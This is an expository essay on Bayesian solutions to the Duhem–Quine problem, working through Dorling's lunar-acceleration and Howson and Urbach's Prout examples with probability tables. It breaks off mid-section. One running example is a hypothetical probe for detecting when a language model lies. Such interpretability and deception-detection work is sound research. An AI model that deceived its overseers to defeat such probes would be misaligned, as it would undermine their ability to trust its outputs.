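# How Bayesian accounts of the Duhem–Quine problem apportion blame when an alignment experiment fails

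## Why a failed experiment does not say what was wrong

In the philosophy of science, the Duhem–Quine problem is how to decide what to blame when a prediction fails. Scientists hardly ever derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also assume things about their instruments, their data and the conditions of the test. If the predicted result does not appear, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these other assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued this for physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment* in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in the 1950s. Since then, Jon Dorling, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, and Michael Strevens have used probability theory to work out how much blame the hypothesis and each of the other assumptions should bear.

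The same problem comes up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A team proposes a method and predicts what it will do, but the prediction fails when they test it. Critics conclude that the method does not work. Its defenders answer that the data had wrong labels, or that nobody tuned the method properly. The defenders are sometimes right, but the failed test alone does not show which side is correct.

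### Duhem's argument

Duhem began with a contrast between physics and physiology. A physiologist who believes that certain nerve roots carry the fibres for movement can cut one and watch whether part of the body stops moving, and while he watches he can put his theory aside. A physicist has no such option, because without theory nobody can adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. (Duhem granted that a physiologist with a thermometer is in the same position. He just borrows his theories from the physicists.)

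Duhem's main example is an experiment in optics by Otto Wiener. F. E. Neumann had assumed that in polarised light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener deduced that, if so, a beam reflected off glass at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. He set up the conditions, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But to predict the bands, Wiener had also assumed that light vibrates at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity, and that a photographic plate darkens in step with that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that if potential energy measures the intensity instead, Neumann's assumption is compatible with Wiener's result.

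The core hypothesis, h, is the claim that a test is meant to examine. An auxiliary hypothesis, a, is an assumption needed to derive the prediction from h. The evidence, e, is the observed result. When an experiment fails, e conflicts with what h and a together predict, so h and a are not both true. John Worrall explains in *Philosophy of Science* that, however many auxiliaries there are, one may infer from a false prediction that at least one premise is false, but never by logic alone that the false one is h.

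Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness is from symptoms in the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and look at the wheels one at a time.

Duhem also concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning single tests that refute one theory and thereby establish its rival. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, and many took this to prove that light is a wave and not a stream of particles. Duhem objected that the result contradicted Newton's system of optics as a whole, so physicists might have been able to build a different particle theory to fit it. He added that even refuting every particle theory would not prove that light is a wave in a medium, since a physicist can never be sure of having listed all the possible hypotheses. This second objection matters for the arithmetic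 below because "h is false" covers every alternative to h, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### A modest thesis and a stronger one

Duhem's thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests, and it leaves open that physicists can have good reason to blame one hypothesis. He wrote that a physicist who blames a hypothesis h implicitly accepts everything else that went into the prediction, and that "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence." Worrall also reads Duhem as allowing that a failed prediction can be a good, though never conclusive, reason to reject h if there are independent grounds for thinking the auxiliaries more likely to be true than h. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not even imply that one could always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else.

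Quine went further and pictured all of a person's beliefs as one web that meets experience only at its edges, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but sees none might give up that belief, or he might decide that he is on another street or hallucinating. Quine thought some of these options were more sensible than others. He thought people prefer the change that disturbs the fewest central beliefs, and he attributed that preference to psychology and convenience.

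Strevens uses the name "Quine–Duhem thesis" for the claim, stronger than Duhem's, that there is no principled way to divide the blame. Gershman (2019) similarly describes the thesis as the view that the problem of assigning credit between central and auxiliary hypotheses is insoluble. The thesis is a pessimistic answer to the Duhem–Quine *problem*, which is the question of how to divide the blame. One can accept everything Duhem wrote about Wiener and Foucault and still reject the thesis.

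The thesis does not follow from the logic. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, separate a logical form of the problem from an epistemic one. In the logical form, we know only that some member of a set is false, which is no reason to suspect one member more than another. Working scientists usually know more. They may know that one assumption has survived many checks while another was a guess, which can justify suspecting the guess. Deborah Mayo, who rejects the Bayesian treatment of the problem, agrees in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996) that scientists have more than formal logic to work with, and that the remaining task is to show good grounds for placing the error.

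History counts against any simple rule for deciding which assumption to blame. In the nineteenth century, Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. Newton's theory also gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and astronomers again proposed a new planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. The discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes these two cases to show that Duhem's own remedy, the "good sense" of scientists, helps little. That seems right if good sense is supposed to give certainty. It is a weaker objection to the idea that astronomers could have had better or worse reasons for their choices before they knew how either search would end.

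Imre Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, treated this kind of defence as a normal part of science. On his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members have decided not to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliaries that they adjust or replace when a prediction fails. His imaginary Newtonian sees a planet stray from its predicted path and proposes an unseen second planet. When telescopes find nothing, he proposes that a dust cloud hides it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he doubts the satellite's instruments. Lakatos thought this could be good science, so long as the changes kept leading to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions came true. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, took up the separate question of whether scientists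 who protect a theory this way are also reasoning well about what is probably true, and set out to show that they can be.

### A lie detector that fails its test

Suppose a team wants to detect when a language model is lying. The team collects answers from the model, some honest and some known to be lies. For each answer, it records the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text) at one layer. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the lies from the honest answers using only these activations, and the probe does this well. The team predicts that the probe will also detect new lies on topics that were not in its training data. On a test set that is half lies and half honest answers, the probe scores 50%, no better than chance.

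The core hypothesis h is that the probe has found the model's representation of deception. If h is false, the probe has picked up something else that happened to go along with lying in the training data, such as a style of wording. To get from h to the prediction, the team also needs these auxiliaries:

- **The labels are correct.** If somebody scrambled the labels on the test answers, even a perfect lie detector would score about 50%.
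- **The layer is suitable.** On the new topics the model may form its representation of deception only at a later layer than the one the probe reads.
- **The training was adequate.** A probe can have the right direction in the activations and a badly placed cut-off. It then calls every answer a lie, and is right half the time.
- **The test items really involve deception.** The model may have believed some of the false things it said, in which case it made a mistake and did not lie.

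From now on a stands for all four together, so a is false if even one of them fails. This makes a less probable than it looks. A researcher who gives each auxiliary a probability of 0.9, and treats them as independent, should give a only about 0.66. (The 0.9 is an invented figure, for something that a careful team checks but cannot guarantee. At 0.95 each, the product is 0.81.)

Each auxiliary must be defined narrowly enough that it can fail while h is true. If the layer held no trace of deception even during training, the probe could not have found the representation there, and "the layer was unsuitable" would just be another way of saying that h is false. Dorling faces the same difficulty in his historical cases. He wants the probabilities of h and a to be independent before the result is known, and he thinks a suitably restricted definition of the auxiliary will achieve this.

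The team is a little better off than Duhem's doctor because it can test some of its assumptions separately, by relabeling the test answers or trying another layer. But each check relies on further assumptions.

### Bayes' rule

In the Bayesian approach a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prior is the probability that a hypothesis has just before someone learns e, and the posterior is its probability just after. Bayes' rule connects them:

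P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The vertical bar means "supposing that". P(e | h) is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence on the supposition that h is true. P(e) is the overall probability of the evidence, which comes from adding up the two ways it could arise:

P(e) = P(e | h) × P(h) + P(e | not-h) × P(not-h)

In the probe example, with numbers invented for illustration, let P(h) be 0.6, since the probe did well in training but could have done so by relying on wording. Let P(e | h) be 0.2, since something else could have gone wrong with the test. Let P(e | not-h) be 0.8, since a probe that had learned a style of wording would usually fail on new topics but might pass if the style recurred. The numerator of Bayes' rule is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and P(e) is 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, so the posterior of h is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27.

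The odds form gives the same answer with less work. The odds on h are the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule becomes:

posterior odds = [P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)] × prior odds

The prior odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, and the posterior odds are 3/8. Odds of m/n correspond to a probability of m/(m + n), which here is 3/11, or 0.27 again. A researcher who started at 0.9 would have prior odds of 9 and end at a probability of 0.69. One who kept the prior of 0.6 but thought that a lucky style of wording would make the probe succeed more often when h is false, so that P(e | not-h) was only 0.4, would end at 0.43.

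Dorling also recommends odds because he thinks the ordinary scale from 0 to 1 creates a kind of psychological illusion by squeezing together the probabilities near the top. Evidence that divides the odds by three lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.75 to 0.50, which looks serious, but from 0.95 only to 0.86.

### The four combinations

The figure of 0.2 for P(e | h) hides Duhem's problem. If h is true and the test was sound, the probe should have succeeded, so the whole 0.2 must come from cases where an auxiliary failed. To make this explicit, we can consider the four combinations in which h and the auxiliary are each true or false, and give the evidence a likelihood under each.

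Let P(a) be 0.7, which lies between the two products worked out above, and let h and a be initially independent. A faulty test need not ruin the result completely (a few bad labels would only lower the score), so let the likelihood of e be 2/3 when h is true and a is false. Then P(e | h) = 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, as before. When h is false, the likelihood stays at 0.8 whether or not a holds. These values are again illustrative.

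| Combination | In the probe example | Before e | Likelihood of e | After e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | Representation found, test sound | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| h without a | Representation found, test faulty | 0.18 | 2/3 | 0.27 |
| a without h | Something else found, test sound | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| neither | Something else found, test faulty | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

Each number in the last column is the prior times the likelihood, divided by 0.44, the sum of those products. The failed prediction rules out the combination in the first row and leaves three others possible.

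The zero is a slight idealisation. A probe that is right 80% of the time in general would still get five or fewer out of ten test items right about 3% of the time. With 200 items, it would almost never get half or fewer right.

Before the test, the probabilities of h and a added up to 1.3. Afterwards they cannot add up to more than 1, because h and a can no longer both be true. Together they must therefore lose at least 0.3. The refutation alone establishes only this minimum, and either h or a could lose nothing. In the table they lose 0.52 together, more than the minimum, because some of the probability goes to the last row, where both are false. People arguing over a failed method tend to forget that the labels can be bad and the method useless too.

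How the loss divides between h and a depends on the other probabilities. If P(a) had been 0.9 instead of 0.7, because the team had checked its test more thoroughly, the probability of h would have fallen to 0.11. If any fault in the test had been certain to reduce the probe to chance, with a probability of 1 instead of 2/3, the probability of h would have fallen only to 0.36.

The result also makes h and a dependent, although they started out independent. If the team later shows that all four auxiliaries were true, only the third row is left, and h is false. If it shows instead that a was false, and learns nothing more, the second and fourth rows remain and the probability of h rises back to 0.56, slightly below where it began.

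## Dorling's calculation: when the auxiliary takes nearly all the blame

In the probe example, the failed test substantially lowered the probability of both h and a. In Dorling's best-known example, h keeps almost all of its probability, while a loses almost all of its own. He published it in 1979 in *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem*. (Personalism is the reading of probability as personal belief.) In the abstract, which PhilArchive reproduces, he calls it a "quasi-historical numerical example". The episode is real, but the probabilities are his estimates of what an astronomer of the time would have believed.

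### The moon's acceleration

Eighteenth-century astronomers compared ancient eclipse records with later observations and found that the moon seems to be speeding up. Van Flandern (1970), in *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon*, puts the effect at about 10 arcseconds multiplied by the square of the time in centuries. At that rate, the moon is 10 arcseconds ahead of where a steady speed would have put it after one century, and 4,000 arcseconds ahead, about twice its apparent width, after twenty.

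In 1787 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained this from Newton's theory. The sun's pull slightly weakens the earth's hold on the moon. The size of this effect depends on the shape of the earth's orbit, which the other planets are slowly making more circular. As the orbit becomes more circular, the effect shrinks, so the moon moves closer to the earth and goes round it faster. Laplace's figure for the acceleration agreed with the observed one, and astronomers counted this as a triumph for Newton.

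In 1853 the English astronomer John Couch Adams, in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion*, called Laplace's explanation "essentially incomplete". Part of the sun's pull acts along the moon's path. It raises the rate at which the moon sweeps out area around the earth in one part of the month and lowers it in another, and Laplace had assumed that the two effects cancel. Adams showed that they do not quite cancel while the earth's orbit is changing shape. By Van Flandern's figures, the corrected theory accounts for only about 6 of the 10 arcseconds. Over twenty centuries, the missing 4 would put the moon almost its own width from its predicted place.

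So the same observation first agreed with the prediction and later conflicted with it, and only the mathematics had changed. Dorling calls this "an almost perfect controlled experiment" for a philosopher who wants to compare how scientists react to success and to failure. Astronomers had treated the agreement as striking evidence for Newton's theory, but they dismissed the conflict as a minor embarrassment and blamed something else.

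Here h is the part of Newtonian theory that Laplace and Adams used. The auxiliary concerns the earth's rotation, which was the astronomers' clock. If the earth turns more slowly, each day lasts longer and the moon travels further in it, so the moon seems to speed up even if its real speed has not changed. Tidal friction, the drag of the tides on the turning earth, could slow the rotation. Dorling also mentions permanent winds, the expansion of the crust as mountains form, and changes in the density of the upper atmosphere. His auxiliary a is that all such influences together account for no more than about a tenth of the observed acceleration. The evidence e is the observed acceleration itself.

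The astronomers kept h and gave up a. In the 1860s Charles-Eugène Delaunay and William Ferrel independently suggested that the tides were slowing the earth's rotation. *The Hill–Brown Theory of the Moon's Motion* (Wilson 2010) recounts that Harold Spencer Jones conclusively proved the rotation was slowing only in 1939. The astronomers had therefore blamed the right assumption, but for some eighty years they could not be sure. Dorling wanted to know whether they were reasoning well in the meantime.

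### From 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.897 and 0.003

Dorling assigns a prior of 0.9 to h, because Newton's theory had an excellent record, and 0.6 to a, because the assumption about the earth's rotation was only plausible. The acceleration was already known by 1853, so "prior" here means before anyone knew that the theory and the observation disagreed. Mayo doubts that anyone could easily justify a figure as high as 0.9. Dorling treats h and a as independent, which determines the prior probabilities of the four combinations in the table below. The remaining inputs are the likelihoods of e.

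If h and a are both true, the moon should accelerate at the lower rate, so the likelihood of e is 0.

If a is false, something is disturbing the earth's rotation by an unknown amount, so nobody can predict from Newton's theory or a rival how fast the moon should seem to accelerate. Dorling puts the chance of the disturbance producing the observed figure at 1/20, because the effect must have the right sign and the right size to within 10%. He uses the same 1/20 whether h is true or false.

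If a is true and h is false, some rival theory of gravitation has to explain the acceleration without appealing to the earth's rotation. Dorling thinks very few rivals would predict an effect of this kind, and he gives those few 1/50 of the rivals' total probability. Even they would have only the same 1/20 chance of predicting the right size, so the likelihood is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1/1000.

| Combination | In the lunar case | Before e | Likelihood of e | Product | After e |
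|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | Newton right, rotation steady | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h without a | Newton right, rotation disturbed | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| a without h | Newton wrong, rotation steady | 0.06 | 1/1000 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| neither | Newton wrong, rotation disturbed | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.02006, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The probability of h comes entirely from the second row and falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of a comes entirely from the third row and falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

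The two rows in which a is false show why h remains so probable. Before e, "h without a" was nine times as probable as "neither", and it still is afterwards, because e is equally likely in both cases. So if the earth's rotation is disturbed, the moon's acceleration is no evidence for or against Newton's theory. Only "a without h" could gain at the expense of h, but it was improbable to begin with and made e very unlikely. The probability of a therefore falls sharply, because a can now be true only if h is false.

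### The same result in odds

In his 1982 typescript Dorling reduced the calculation to two short formulas. He started from the odds form of Bayes' rule and split each likelihood according to whether a is true:

posterior odds on h = [P(e | h and a) × P(a) + P(e | h without a) × P(not-a)] / [P(e | a without h) × P(a) + P(e | neither) × P(not-a)] × prior odds on h

This step assumes that h and a are independent. If the probability of a depended on whether h was true, the numerator and the denominator would need different values of P(a). Dorling says that one could do the analysis without this assumption, but the formulas would be more complicated.

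Let k be the chance of getting the right figure by luck (his 1/20), and let r be the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories which would produce such an effect (his 1/50). The first term in the numerator is 0, which leaves k × P(not-a) on top. The denominator is r × k × P(a) + k × P(not-a). Dividing both by k × P(not-a) gives

posterior odds on h = prior odds on h / (1 + r × prior odds on a)

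The same steps with h and a exchanged give

posterior odds on a = r × P(not-h) × prior odds on a

The prior odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 on h and 0.6 / 0.4 = 3/2 on a. The first formula divides 9 by 1 + 3/100, which gives odds of 900/103 on h, or a probability of 900/1003, the 0.897 in the table. The second formula multiplies 3/2 by 1/50 and by 1/10, which gives odds of 0.003 on a and a probability of about 0.003. So the failed prediction multiplies the odds on h by 100/103 and the odds on a by 1/500.

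Neither formula contains k, because it appeared in every term and cancelled. Dorling could have used 1/10, 1/5 or 1/2 and got the same result. This surprised him, as he had thought in 1979 that the lopsided result depended on the precision of astronomy. The formulas show that it could arise equally well in a field whose predictions are only qualitative.

Precision matters when a prediction succeeds. Suppose Laplace's calculation had been correct, so that h and a together predicted the observed acceleration. The likelihood in the first row of the table would then be 1 instead of 0, and if the other rows stayed the same, the probability of h would rise to 0.996 and that of a to 0.964. Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018) reports these figures from the 1979 paper. If the prediction had been so loose that it would match by luck half the time, the probability of h would have risen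 only to 0.972.

The calculation therefore reproduces the astronomers' uneven reactions. Success reduces the probability that Newton's theory is false from 0.100 to about 0.004, while failure raises it only to 0.103. The success multiplies the odds on Newton's theory by about 30, and the failure divides them by 1.03. About 115 such failures would be needed to cancel one such success, if each failure involved a new auxiliary and the same probabilities. Dorling concluded that a theory could face a long run of refutations with only occasional successes and still become more probable on average.

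This is close to Lakatos's picture of a research programme, but Dorling did not mean it to excuse ignoring failures. In a passage from his 1979 paper that Critical Rationalism quotes, he says he wants to attack the "cavalier attitude" to refutations that he found in Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and some followers of Thomas Kuhn. He thought this attitude was justified only under strict conditions, including that h be substantially more probable than 1/2 and that no plausible rival easily explain the result.

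### Why so few rivals could explain the result

Much of the argument depends on the figure of 1/50, so its source matters. No prediction about the moon follows from "Newton's theory is false" alone, because that claim doesn't specify another theory of gravitation. To find the likelihood of e when h is false, one has to work out how likely e is under each rival theory and average the results, weighting each by the probability of that rival.

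Dorling argues that most of the serious rivals to Newton's theory in the mid-nineteenth century had just as much trouble as it did explaining the moon's acceleration. He reasons that a theory whose equations of motion work the same way forwards and backwards in time should not produce a lasting acceleration of this kind. This covers many theories, including several that explained gravity by particles or fluids pushing on the planets. The exceptions, such as some theories in which gravity takes time to travel, tended to produce far too large an effect. Laplace had shown that for one attractive class of such theories, gravity would have to travel enormously faster than light to keep the effect small enough.

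The 1/50 estimates how a typical astronomer would have spread his belief over the alternatives to Newton, with some set aside for theories nobody had yet thought of. Dorling considered it generous to the rivals. That is hard to check for the unknown theories, since nobody can work out what they would predict. But the result does not depend on the exact figure. If r were 1/10 instead of 1/50, h would end at 0.887 and a at 0.015.

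The likelihoods of the result under h and under its rivals must also be equal if a is false. Dorling's reason is that an unknown disturbance masks any differences between the theories. Newton's theory and a rival may imply slightly different accelerations for an undisturbed earth, but with a disturbance of unknown size added, nobody could say which theory made the observed figure more likely. This seems right for the moon, and it should be right whenever the failure of a makes the experiment uninformative. It is wrong where the details of the result fit h better than its rivals even though a is false, and a failed prediction can then raise the probability of h.

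### Why the more probable hypothesis can suffer more

The lunar calculation gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.6. It is natural to suspect that this difference determined the result, and Dorling himself had supposed that it explained much of why the auxiliary took the blame. In 1982 he tested the idea by changing the numbers.

First he raised the prior of a. The formula for h shows that this lowers h's final probability, because the odds on h are divided by a number that grows with the odds on a. But r is so small that h loses much probability only when the prior of a is very high. Even at odds of 50 to 1 on a, a probability of about 0.98, the failure only halves the odds on h, which lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.82. With a prior of 0.99, the auxiliary starts out more probable than the theory but still takes most of the blame, falling to 0.165 while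 the theory falls to 0.75.

Dorling then swapped the original priors, giving 0.6 to h and 0.9 to a. The odds on h go from 1.5 to 1.5 / 1.18, so h ends at 0.56. The odds on a are 9 × 1/50 × 0.4, or 0.072, so a ends at 0.067. Although h began as the less probable of the two, it loses only 0.04, while a loses 0.83. Dorling expected most philosophers to find this surprising. He also thought this case might describe some real astronomers, who doubted whether Newton's theory was accurate enough for the moon and took seriously the objection that tidal friction was too weak to matter.

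Dorling saw little sense in asking whether a nineteenth-century scientist "really" gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, since the answer depends on how much one takes the theory to claim. No scientist of the time was committed to the theory being exactly right at every distance and for all time. The auxiliary a, however, is a definite claim, so there is in principle a fact about how someone would have bet on it. Dorling guessed that astronomers' probabilities for a ranged from a little under 1/2 to about 0.99, and his qualitative conclusion holds across that range. Much lower values are unusual, because scientists seldom base a prediction on an assumption they think is probably false.

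Dorling concludes that which hypothesis loses more probability depends on what the alternatives were and how well they predicted the result, as well as on the prior probabilities. Newton's theory was safe because its serious rivals had also failed to predict the moon's acceleration, so the observation gave astronomers no reason to prefer any of them. If no rival could produce e at all, r is 0, and the formulas leave the odds on h unchanged and reduce the odds on a to 0.

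This makes the first of the two conditions from 1979 less important than Dorling had thought. The protection does not require h to be probable. If h had begun at 0.3, with a still at 0.6 and r at 1/50, it would have ended at 0.29. Defenders of h could then fairly say that the experiment had not refuted it, but not that anyone should believe it, because its probability was low from the start.

### When the rivals do predict the result

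Dorling contrasts astronomy with the social sciences, where he thinks it is usually easy to find plausible rival theories that predict the embarrassing result. His example is Karl Marx's prediction, as he reads it, that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose instead, and nearly every rival theory had led people to expect that, so Marxists could not protect their theory as astronomers had protected Newton's.

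The extreme case is a crucial experiment that goes against h and in favour of its main rival. If practically all of the probability outside h belongs to theories that predict e, then r is about 1. The odds on h are now divided by 1 + P(a)/P(not-a). Since P(a) and P(not-a) add up to 1, that is the same as 1/P(not-a), and the formulas become

posterior odds on h = P(not-a) × prior odds on h

posterior odds on a = P(not-h) × prior odds on a

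With the original priors, the odds on h fall from 9 to 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, a probability of 0.783. The odds on a fall from 1.5 to 0.15, a probability of 0.130. The next table compares these results with the lunar case for Dorling's three pairs of priors.

| Prior of h | Prior of a | h after e, r = 1/50 | a after e, r = 1/50 | h after e, r = 1 | a after e, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.783 | 0.130 |
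| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.751 | 0.165 | 0.083 | 0.908 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.560 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.783 |

When r is 1, the intuitive rule is correct, and the more probable of the two hypotheses loses less credibility. Only the chance that the test was faulty now protects h. The first row obscures how much the rivals matter, because with a at only 0.6 there was always a good chance that the test was faulty, and h survives whatever the value of r. In the other two rows, changing r reverses the verdict on h. Someone who was 99% sure of a and 90% sure of h should go on believing h if its rivals also failed to predict e, but should almost entirely give it up if they succeeded.

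The short formula for a crucial experiment needs one more condition, which is easy to overlook. Setting r to 1 still leaves the factor k in the likelihood for "a without h", so it still treats the rivals as needing luck to get the exact figure. A rival that predicts the exact figure needs no luck. In that case its likelihood is 1, and k no longer cancels. Dorling gives a separate formula for this later in the typescript:

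posterior odds on h = k / (k + prior odds on a) × prior odds on h

With Dorling's original priors and k at 1/20, the odds on h fall from 9 to 9/31, which puts its probability at 0.225. The probability of the auxiliary rises from 0.6 to 0.75, because by far the best explanation of such an exact match is now that the test is sound and the rival is right.

The two formulas agree when k is 1, meaning a faulty test would be certain to give the same result as a sound test of a false h. This is often roughly true when e is the absence of an effect, since a broken instrument also detects nothing. The lie detector's score of 50% was a result of this type. Multiplying the prior odds of 1.5 on h by the 0.3 probability that a was false gives odds of 0.45, or a probability of 0.31. The fuller calculation gave 0.27 because it used a somewhat lower probability of the failure for a faulty test of a good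 probe than for any test of a bad one.

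## Howson and Urbach: when the details of a failure favour the theory

Dorling's lunar calculation assumes that, if something is disturbing the earth's rotation, the moon's observed acceleration is equally likely whether Newton's theory is true or false. In *Scientific reasoning* (2005; first edition 1989), Howson and Urbach give an example where that assumption fails. The measured value in their example was close to the prediction, and a near miss may be more likely if the theory is true than if it is false.

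### Prout's hypothesis and the weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that hydrogen is the building block of all the other elements, which would make every atomic weight a whole multiple of hydrogen's. The measurements did not quite fit. With hydrogen at 1, chlorine was measured at 35.83 instead of 36. According to Critical Rationalism, Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson blamed such gaps on experimental error and adjusted the values to fit the hypothesis.

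In his 1815 paper, Prout cites Thomson's measurement of chlorine gas, 2.483 times the density of air. His own calculation gave 2.5, which he decided could not be far from the truth. That figure makes chlorine exactly 36 times as heavy as hydrogen, whereas Thomson's would have made it about 35.8. Not everyone accepted such adjustments. *Experimental Researches on Atomic Weights*, a later paper in the *Philosophical Transactions*, rejects the values that Thomson used for silver and chlorine, and says that many of Thomson's experiments contradict one another.

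Here h is Prout's hypothesis, a is the assumption that the chemists' methods were accurate enough to give the true weight, and e is the measured value of 35.83.

### From 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.878 and 0.073

Howson and Urbach use the same priors as Dorling, 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a. They think chemists like Prout and Thomson were fairly certain of h and less certain of a, but still considered a more likely true than false. The posteriors are 0.878 for h and 0.073 for a. These figures follow if h and a are independent and the evidence has a probability of 0.02 given h without a, and 0.01 given each of the other two combinations it doesn't rule out.

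| Combination | In the chlorine case | Before e | Likelihood of e | Product | After e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | Whole multiple, good measurement | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h without a | Whole multiple, poor measurement | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| a without h | Not a whole multiple, good measurement | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| neither | Not a whole multiple, poor measurement | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

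The value of 0.01 is reasonable because, if h is false, chlorine's weight is no more likely to lie near a whole number than anywhere else. There are 100 two-decimal values from 35.50 to 36.49, so each has a probability of about 1/100, even if the measurements are poor.

If h is true and the measurements are poor, they scatter around 36, and values near 36 are more common than values near 35.5. A likelihood of 0.02 comes from spreading the measurements evenly over a quarter of a unit on each side of 36, which is slightly too favourable to Prout's hypothesis. If the measurements instead follow a bell curve centred on 36, the likelihood of 35.83 cannot exceed about 0.014 however wide the curve is, and the final probability of h would be 0.84.

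The advantage disappears if the measurements are very poor. Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis*, a set of exercises on the 1815 data, puts the uncertainty in chlorine's density at about half the density of hydrogen. With errors that large, 35.83 is about as likely under h as under its denial, so the measurement is almost no evidence for or against Prout's hypothesis. It supports h only if the errors are large enough to explain the gap between 35.83 and 36 but small enough to keep most results close to 36.

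The probability of the auxiliary a falls from 0.6 to 0.073 in the chlorine case but to 0.003 in the lunar case, although the priors are the same. The moon's acceleration was fifty times less likely under "a without h" than under the other two surviving combinations, because so few rivals to Newton's theory would predict it. The chlorine value doesn't require a particular rival theory, since 35.83 is no more surprising than any other number if Prout was wrong and the measurements were good. The odds on a therefore fall by a factor of 19 in the chlorine case, compared with 500 in the lunar case.

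The theory's probability also falls a little more than in the lunar case, where it ended at 0.897, but it would have fallen much further without the near miss. If all three surviving combinations had a likelihood of 0.01, the probability of h would end at 0.783, as in Dorling's crucial experiment with the same priors.

### What Howson and Urbach claim for the method

Howson and Urbach require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. They compare this to deductive logic, which shows what follows from premises without establishing that they are true. So the calculation shows that someone who began with 0.9 and 0.6, and accepted those likelihoods, should have ended at 0.878 and 0.073. It does not establish whether anyone should have begun with those probabilities, a question that critics of personal priors raise forcefully.

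Howson and Urbach also make a historical claim. Prout and Thomson kept the hypothesis and doubted the measurements, which is the response the calculation supports for people with their beliefs. Howson and Urbach conclude from such agreement between Bayes' rule and what scientists did "that the Bayesian model is essentially correct", in a passage that Mayo quotes. Mayo answers that being able to reconstruct an episode this way does not show that the model is correct.

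She seems right about this example. Howson and Urbach chose the priors to describe chemists who trusted the hypothesis more than the measurements, so it is no great surprise that those chemists kept the hypothesis. Their reply to another objection weakens the historical argument further. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had concluded from experiments that people do not reason as Bayesians at all. Howson and Urbach answered that people make mistakes, and that systematic departures from Bayes' rule do not show that it is the wrong account of correct reasoning. That is a fair defence of the rule as a standard, but if such departures hardly count against the rule, examples of people reasoning as it prescribes can hardly give it much support.

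The method also fits Prout's opponents. Howson and Urbach tried a prior of 0.7 for h, which still leaves h well ahead of a, with posteriors of 0.65 and 0.21. Critical Rationalism objects that 0.7 is still too high, because chemists on the Continent had always been sceptical, and by mid-century the Belgian chemist Jean Stas had decided that Prout's law was an illusion. A sceptic who began with, say, 0.3 for h and kept everything else the same would end at 0.26 for h and 0.45 for a, and would reasonably blame Prout's hypothesis. Better methods should have worried even the believers, since someone who gave h 0.9 but had come to trust the measurements at 0.95 would end at 0.47 for h.

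Critical Rationalism also objects that the case for Prout's hypothesis came from the same kind of measurements that his defenders then blamed. If so, h and a are not independent, since doubts about the measurements should also lower confidence in h. But dropping independence alone barely changes the result. With priors of 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of h after the failure is still 0.857 under the strongest positive dependence those priors allow. The objection is stronger against the prior of 0.9 itself. A chemist who gives the measurements only a 0.6 probability of being reliable, and has no other reason to believe in whole multiples, should not start with so much confidence in h.

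Prout was wrong. Natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, which chemical methods could not separate. The measurement was also poor, as the modern value is about 35.45. The last row of the table was therefore the true one, though the calculation gives it a probability of only 0.049. Prout and Thomson did not necessarily reason badly from what they believed, but a high posterior is little guide to the truth when it depends on a prior that was too high.

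### How a failed prediction can raise the probability of h

In the chlorine case, the near miss softened the blow to h. A more favourable result could have cancelled it altogether or reversed it. Dorling gives the general formula in his 1982 typescript, where he no longer assumes that e is equally likely with and without h once a is false:

posterior odds on h = P(e | h without a) / [P(e | neither) + P(e | a without h) × prior odds on a] × prior odds on h

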